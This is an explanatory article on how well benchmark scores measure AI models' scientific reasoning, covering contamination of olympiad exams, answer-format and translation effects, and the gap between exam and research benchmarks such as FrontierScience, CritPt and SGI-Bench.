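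OpenAI released o3-mini a few days before the 2025 AIME, an American qualifying exam with 30 problems. Its score of 86.7 percent shows that a model could do very well on the exam without having trained on it. GPT-5 came out about six months after the exam, so contamination could have raised its score of 95.0 percent.

New exams can still contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the 30 AIME problems. One asks for the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 and 97 are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Most of the eight problems were easy. Even if o3-mini had solved all eight from memory, it would still have solved about 18 of the other 22.

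Scores on older exams are less reliable. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from the human results, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. This contrast makes contamination the more likely explanation, though the 2024 AIME may have had topics that suit models better than people.

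These competitions have since become too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT. MathArena has retired them and now takes its questions, mostly in monthly sets, from recent research papers. A model's scores on sets from before and after its release are almost always very similar, so recent exposure seems to make little difference there. This is weaker evidence about olympiad papers that have been online for years.

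MathArena's only dedicated visual test has 168 problems from the 2025 Math Kangaroo, each presented as a single image. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9 percent, but it was released a year after the contest, so the problems may have been in its training data. The closest equivalent in the sciences is the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads, which were held weeks after the model's release. It scored just above the gold thresholds used in that test.

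### Four options or an open answer

Yang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, three physics tests in the same week. The model scored 79.7 percent on PhyX with four answer options, 50.4 percent on the open-ended physics problems in OlympiadBench, and 33.4 percent on PhysOlym-A, which is also open-ended. The table includes three of the other models in the study.

| Model | PhyX, four options | OlympiadBench physics | PhysOlym-A |
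|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% | 50.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.8% | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 19.7% | 19.5% |

Some of the PhyX score must be luck. Suppose a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. Its score p is then s + (1 − s)/4, which gives

s = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

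Correcting for a 25 percent chance of guessing the right answer lowers Sonnet's score from 79.7 percent to about 73 percent, or (0.797 − 0.25)/0.75. Blind guessing therefore explains only about 7 of the 46 points between PhyX and PhysOlym-A.

Answer options also let a model guess by elimination. If it can always narrow the options to two on questions it can't solve, it will guess half of those correctly, and a score of 79.7 percent would mean that it solved only 59 percent of the questions. A model can also recheck its work when its result isn't among the options.

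The best evidence that format matters comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that o4-mini scored 45.8 percent on PhyX questions with open answers and 86.9 percent on the same questions with four options. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the second score to 82.5 percent, still 37 points above the first. Strict grading of the open answers may account for some of this gap. If Sonnet benefits from the options as much as o4-mini did, format alone could explain its 29-point drop from PhyX to OlympiadBench.

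However, the questions also differ. OlympiadBench consists of competition problems, which are generally harder than those in PhyX, and Yang tested it without the figures. The drop could therefore come from the format, the difficulty, the missing figures or a combination.

Both OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A use open answers, so the further 17-point drop can't come from a switch away from multiple choice. Yang attributes it mainly to the problems being new and to the removal of contamination. But Yang checked the problems against only four physics datasets, where almost none of them appeared. The problems come from public olympiad archives and Kevin Zhou's training handouts, so Sonnet may well have seen them. SciInstruct alone has eight near-duplicates of problems in PhysOlym-A.

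The grading of PhysOlym-A adds uncertainty. Yang reports that 13.9 percent of the items couldn't be judged, for example because the reference solution consisted of administrative notes or referred only to a figure. If those items counted as wrong, leaving them out would raise Sonnet's score to about 39 percent. Sonnet also graded its own answers, and a stricter comparison that didn't rely on its grading gave 28.7 percent.

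The other models don't show a consistent effect of novelty either. GPT-4o scored almost the same on both open-ended tests, while Qwen3-VL-32B lost 41 points. Qwen may have been trained on more of the OlympiadBench problems, or the two tests may suit different models. Because format, difficulty and novelty change together, the results don't show how much each contributed to Sonnet's 46-point drop. To separate them, researchers would have to test models on old and new questions of similar difficulty, each in both formats. Yang leaves a similar experiment to later work.

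The multiple-choice format also hides differences between models. The scores of the four models in the table are within 10 points of each other on PhyX but span 34 points on OlympiadBench.

Open answers also have a format problem, because the grader has to find the final answer. Yang asked for it in a box. When there was no box, the language model that judged the answers was given only the last 600 characters of the reply. The small Qwen model boxed its answer in 33.8 percent of replies before training and 64.4 percent afterwards. In the training run that Yang examined most closely, the score on PhysOlym-A rose by 17.6 points, and Yang attributes about 3.5 of them to the increase in boxed answers. The true figure could be closer to seven, because the share of replies with a boxed answer rose by 30.6 points and 22.5 percent of boxed answers were already correct before training (0.306 × 22.5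 ≈ 6.9).

The wording of the instructions can also change a score. When Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Google's own figures on MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues traced the low score to the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt.

### Estonian originals and English translations

Yang gave Sonnet 4.5 the same 59 Estonian Physics Olympiad problems in the original Estonian and in English translation. The model solved 18 in Estonian (30.5 percent) and 8 in English (13.6 percent). With half marks for partly correct answers, it scored 38.1 percent in Estonian and 20.3 percent in English, about the same gap.

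Sonnet solved five problems in both languages and failed 38 in both. The evidence for a language effect comes from the other 16, the discordant pairs, of which it solved 13 only in Estonian and three only in English. If language made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that 13 or more would be solved only in Estonian would be 697/65,536, or about 0.011.

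Yang reports this figure as the result of a sign test and also gives a p-value of 0.021 from a McNemar test. For these counts, the McNemar test is the same calculation, except that it also includes equally lopsided results in favour of English, so it does not independently confirm the first result. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 29 points, so the effect is probably real for this model and these problems, but its size is very uncertain.

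The cause is also unclear. Yang suggests that the translations lose information that Estonian vocabulary and grammar make explicit, but didn't test this. A few poor translations could have a large effect on a set of 59 problems. The problems date from 2004 to 2018 and are publicly available, so Sonnet may also have trained on the Estonian originals and their solutions. If so, part of the apparent language effect would come from contamination.

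Ruan and colleagues found much smaller differences when they translated the Chinese school questions in MME-SCI into four other languages. The four commercial models averaged 33.2 percent on the Chinese originals and between 29.9 and 32.6 percent on the translations. The largest drop was o4-mini's, from 37.0 percent in Chinese to between 29.5 and 33.2 percent in the other languages. This American model is unlikely to be better at Chinese than English, so the translations themselves may have made the questions harder. However, Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored slightly higher on one translation than on the Chinese originals.

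MME-SCI is a better guide to the usual effect of translation than a test of one model on 59 problems, because it has 1,019 questions and results for several models. Its results suggest that translation lowers the commercial models' scores by up to about three points on average. Yang expects that models with little training in Estonian would do better in English, but hasn't tested this. In MME-SCI, the ten smallest open models averaged 14.0 percent in Chinese and between 13.2 and 15.4 percent in the other languages, so the Chinese originals had no consistent advantage. At scores that low, though, lucky guesses could easily hide a small effect.

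## Does a high exam score carry over to research problems?

AI companies often treat exam results as a sign that their models can reason about science in general. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) mentions a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before a passage about models speeding up researchers' work.

For people, a high exam score is fairly reliable evidence of research ability. A student who wins a chemistry olympiad medal has usually also learned to handle glassware and to notice when a result looks wrong. People tend to develop these abilities together, so a test of one is some evidence of the others. A model's training doesn't link them in the same way, so anyone who wants to conclude that a high-scoring model can do research has to test it on research tasks too.

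### What an exam problem provides

An exam question normally has a definite answer that the examiner knows, and its text and figures contain all the data needed to find it. Candidates also know that a few hours and the methods in the syllabus are enough.

Researchers have no such guarantees. A biologist analysing gene-sequencing data chooses each step based on the results of the last, and the raw data may contain errors or not answer the question at all. Even with the simple circuit described earlier, with its 12-volt battery and three resistors, a meter on a laboratory bench might show 1.7 amperes instead of 2, and someone would have to find out whether the cause was a resistor, a loose wire or the meter itself.

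Olympiads test some of this in their practical exams, but HiPhO and ScienceArena leave those out. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems in theoretical science, describes even the harder tests with known answers as measuring prerequisites for research.

### FrontierScience: two tracks for the same models

OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, has an olympiad track and a research track, both in physics, chemistry and biology, which allows a direct comparison of the two. OpenAI collected more than 500 olympiad and 200 research questions and published 160 of them (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). The company keeps the rest private to track contamination of the published ones.

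| | Olympiad track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 100 | 60 |
| Writers | 42 former medallists and national coaches | 45 scientists, from doctoral students to professors |
| Intended difficulty | at least that of an international olympiad | at least three to five hours of a researcher's time |
| Answer | a number, formula or short phrase | a longer derivation or explanation |
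| Grading | right or wrong | a 10-point rubric, with 7 points counting as success |
| GPT-5.2 at release | 77% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on the olympiad track, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and tied for first on the research track with the older GPT-5. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5 to 77.1 percent on the olympiad questions and from 18 to 25 percent on the research tasks. These scores are a year old and include none of the current models.

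The 52-point gap is a poor measure of how much harder research is. GPT-5.2's score of 25 percent is not the share of points it earned, since a model that earned six points out of ten on every research task would score zero. Wang and colleagues also didn't test any people, so we don't know how many of the 60 tasks a scientist from a neighbouring field would pass.

Some research tasks also depend on specialist knowledge that reasoning can't easily replace. One sample question is about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes, affects the molecule, and how chemists make the change. The rubric gives one point for a particular method based on sulfur compounds. Full marks on four more points require discussing rings with 16 or 17 shared electrons. The question mentions neither the method nor those numbers.

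The sample answer gave a general account of rings with 18, 20 or 22 shared electrons. It earned nothing for the method and at most half marks on those four points. A model without knowledge of this line of work could lose three points on these items alone, and would then need every other point to pass. A chemist would look up the literature, but the models had no web access.

Parts of the olympiad track may be easier than its authorship suggests. In one sample problem, two large bodies orbit each other, and the task is to find where a small body can stay at rest relative to them on the far side of the heavier one. The answer is −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the large bodies and α is the lighter one's share of their total mass. This is the standard approximation for the third Lagrange point, so a model could have learned it from a textbook.

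In both tracks, Wang and colleagues discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which probably lowered the scores of OpenAI's models in particular. GPT-5 graded all the answers. The team reports that model and human judgements did not differ meaningfully on the research rubrics, but acknowledges that a rubric is less objective than checking a single number.

### CritPt: unpublished physics

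CritPt tests only physics, and its answers are easier to check. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges from their own unpublished research, so a web search won't find the answers. The challenges took over 40 hours of expert work each on average and are meant to resemble a first project for a junior researcher. The physicists also split the challenges into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, to show where a model fails.

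One challenge is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. The computer stores two qubits (units of quantum information) in four physical qubits, which lets it detect many errors and discard the affected runs.

In the first checkpoint, a circuit links the four qubits into two pairs, using one two-qubit gate for each pair. Each gate causes an error with probability p, and the error takes one of 15 equally likely forms, three of which leave the linked pair unchanged. A pair therefore ends in the correct state with probability 1 − 12p/15, and both pairs do with probability (1 − 12p/15)². If p is 1 percent, about 1.6 percent of runs end in the wrong state.

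The second checkpoint measures how good the result is after discarding the runs with visible errors. Damage to only one pair is always visible. The 12 harmful errors fall into three groups of four, and damage stays hidden only if both pairs have errors from the same group. The probability of this is 3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75. With p at 1 percent, only about 0.002 percent of the remaining runs are wrong.

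The full challenge has a fifth qubit and five two-qubit gates, which gives over a million combinations of errors (16⁵, counting "no error" as one possibility for each gate). The answer is a ratio of two polynomials with terms up to p⁵, which is too complicated to guess. A model that can run code could go through all the combinations with a short program.

Other answers are numbers or short programs. The grader runs a submitted program on inputs physicists chose and compares the results with the reference. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

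At release in 2025, GPT-5 had the highest scores on the 70 challenges in the test set:

| GPT-5 | Full challenges | Checkpoints | Checkpoints, given the correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 4.0% | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| Running code | 9.4% | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| Running code and searching the web | 11.7% | 20.8% | 25.6% |

Without tools, GPT-5 scored six points higher on the checkpoints when it received the correct answers to earlier ones, so mistakes carried over from previous steps explain only a small part of its failures.

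Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original problems, with 35.7 percent without tools, about nine times GPT-5's score from a little over a year earlier. The questions are the same, so a change in them can't explain the rise.

The CritPt team has also published a second version that corrects errors, typos and questions that left out necessary information. When Artificial Analysis runs this version, each model gets five attempts at every challenge and can run Python code but has no internet access, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

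When the second version came out, seven leading models solved the same 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43 percent. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 challenges, the "hard subset", towards its overall ranking. In November 2026 it regraded all models after the CritPt team made the grader more robust.

### SGI-Bench: figures from real experiments

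The SGI-Reasoning part of SGI-Bench tests whether a model can read research figures, which FrontierScience and CritPt don't test. It covers nine disciplines, from astronomy to materials science. Its questions use real experimental figures, so a solver has to read the data, know the field and often calculate something. Unlike exam diagrams, which contain what the examiner wants candidates to use, research figures can also contain noise and irrelevant details.

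Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *SciOrch* that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the single models they tested, with 42 percent. They trained a small model to split up each question and send the parts to larger commercial models, and this system reached 49.3 percent. Across SGI-Reasoning and a second test of scientific images, it beat Gemini 3 Pro by 3.7 points, or nine questions out of 240, which could be due to chance.

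If a question counts as solved when any of the models gets it right, the score rises to 89 percent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of the models' combined ability, but note that reaching 89 percent would require knowing which model to trust on each question.

Luck probably accounts for a good part of the 74 percent that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much older GPT-4o reach together. It is unlikely that the two older models can reliably solve another third of the test that Gemini 3 Pro can't. Pooling models, like pass@k, raises the score by allowing more attempts at each problem.

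The 42 percent is also hard to interpret by itself. Misread figures, missing knowledge and faulty reference answers could all have lowered it.

### A narrower skill or a faulty test?

The same models have often done much worse on research questions than on exams:

| Model | Exam-type test | Research-type test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IPhO 2025 theory: 76% of points | CritPt, full challenges: 1.7% |
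| GPT-5.2 | FrontierScience, olympiad track: 77% | FrontierScience, research track: 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | IPhO 2025 theory: 84% of points | SGI-Reasoning: 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, before the Yale audit | PHYBench: 26.5% | CritPt: 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, after the audit | PHYBench: 90.2% | CritPt: 87.5% |

The first three rows suggest that exams measure a narrower skill than research requires. Gemini 2.5 Pro won gold on 12 of the 13 HiPhO papers but solved almost none of the CritPt challenges. Marking explains some of the difference, because CritPt gives no partial credit. But the model also solved only 7.4 percent of the checkpoints, which are much shorter than the challenges. For 2025 models, an olympiad medal was poor evidence that they could do a junior physicist's calculations.

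The last two rows suggest that faulty questions and graders caused much of the gap. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol did almost equally well on problems up to olympiad level and on research-level ones. The auditors' CritPt figure is uncertain, but several models can also reliably solve a large share of the challenges in the second version of CritPt.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12 more, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98 percent on the hardest tier.

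Both explanations are partly right, but for different periods. The models of 2025 really were much weaker on research-level physics, as later gains on the unchanged CritPt problems show, and faulty questions and strict graders made them look weaker still. By late 2026, the best models could solve most research-level physics questions that state all their assumptions and have a single answer.

Those conditions make the questions resemble an exam, however advanced the physics. Repairing a question makes the resemblance closer. When the Yale auditors specified a missing convention in the CritPt question about spins, they did something that a physicist would normally have to do alone, or by asking a colleague. A model that gets the repaired question right has shown that it can do the calculation, but not that it would have noticed the gap. (The original version didn't test that either, because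 its grader accepted only one of the possible answers.)

There is less evidence outside theoretical physics and mathematics. The published scores for FrontierScience's research track and SGI-Reasoning are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better on both. Neither test has had a public audit like the one at Yale.

### Open problems and experiments

Models can also do more than solve exam-like problems. GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when OpenAI released it. In some cases, nobody could have known beforehand whether a solution could be found.

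Researchers have begun to build benchmarks from such problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) uses questions that were open and accepts proofs that experts have reviewed, whereas some similar collections accept only answers that a program can check. OpenProblemBench uses problems whose final answers are still unknown. Benchmarks of this kind have no answer key, so grading takes more work.

Success in mathematics is good evidence that models can find new arguments. It is weaker evidence about experimental science, because a mathematician can establish a result by reasoning alone, without new measurements. Experts or software can also check a proof, so a model can make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works.

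A chemist who suspects that a molecule blocks an enzyme has to make the molecule and test it. Each attempt can take weeks, and a negative result may only mean that the sample was impure. Reasoning can help the chemist choose a better experiment, but the measurement is still necessary. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be useful to a mathematician who can check its answers with a proof checker, but impractical for a laboratory that has to test each one by experiment.

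OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience doesn't test whether models form new hypotheses or work with real experimental systems. Some newer benchmarks come closer to a researcher's daily work. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierPhysics, where a model reviews the literature, carries out simulations or analyses and submits a manuscript with its results. It also runs Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks taken from real research workflows, including 19 in the life sciences. In both, the model works entirely on a computer, so it never has to find out why an instrument's readings change from one day to the next.
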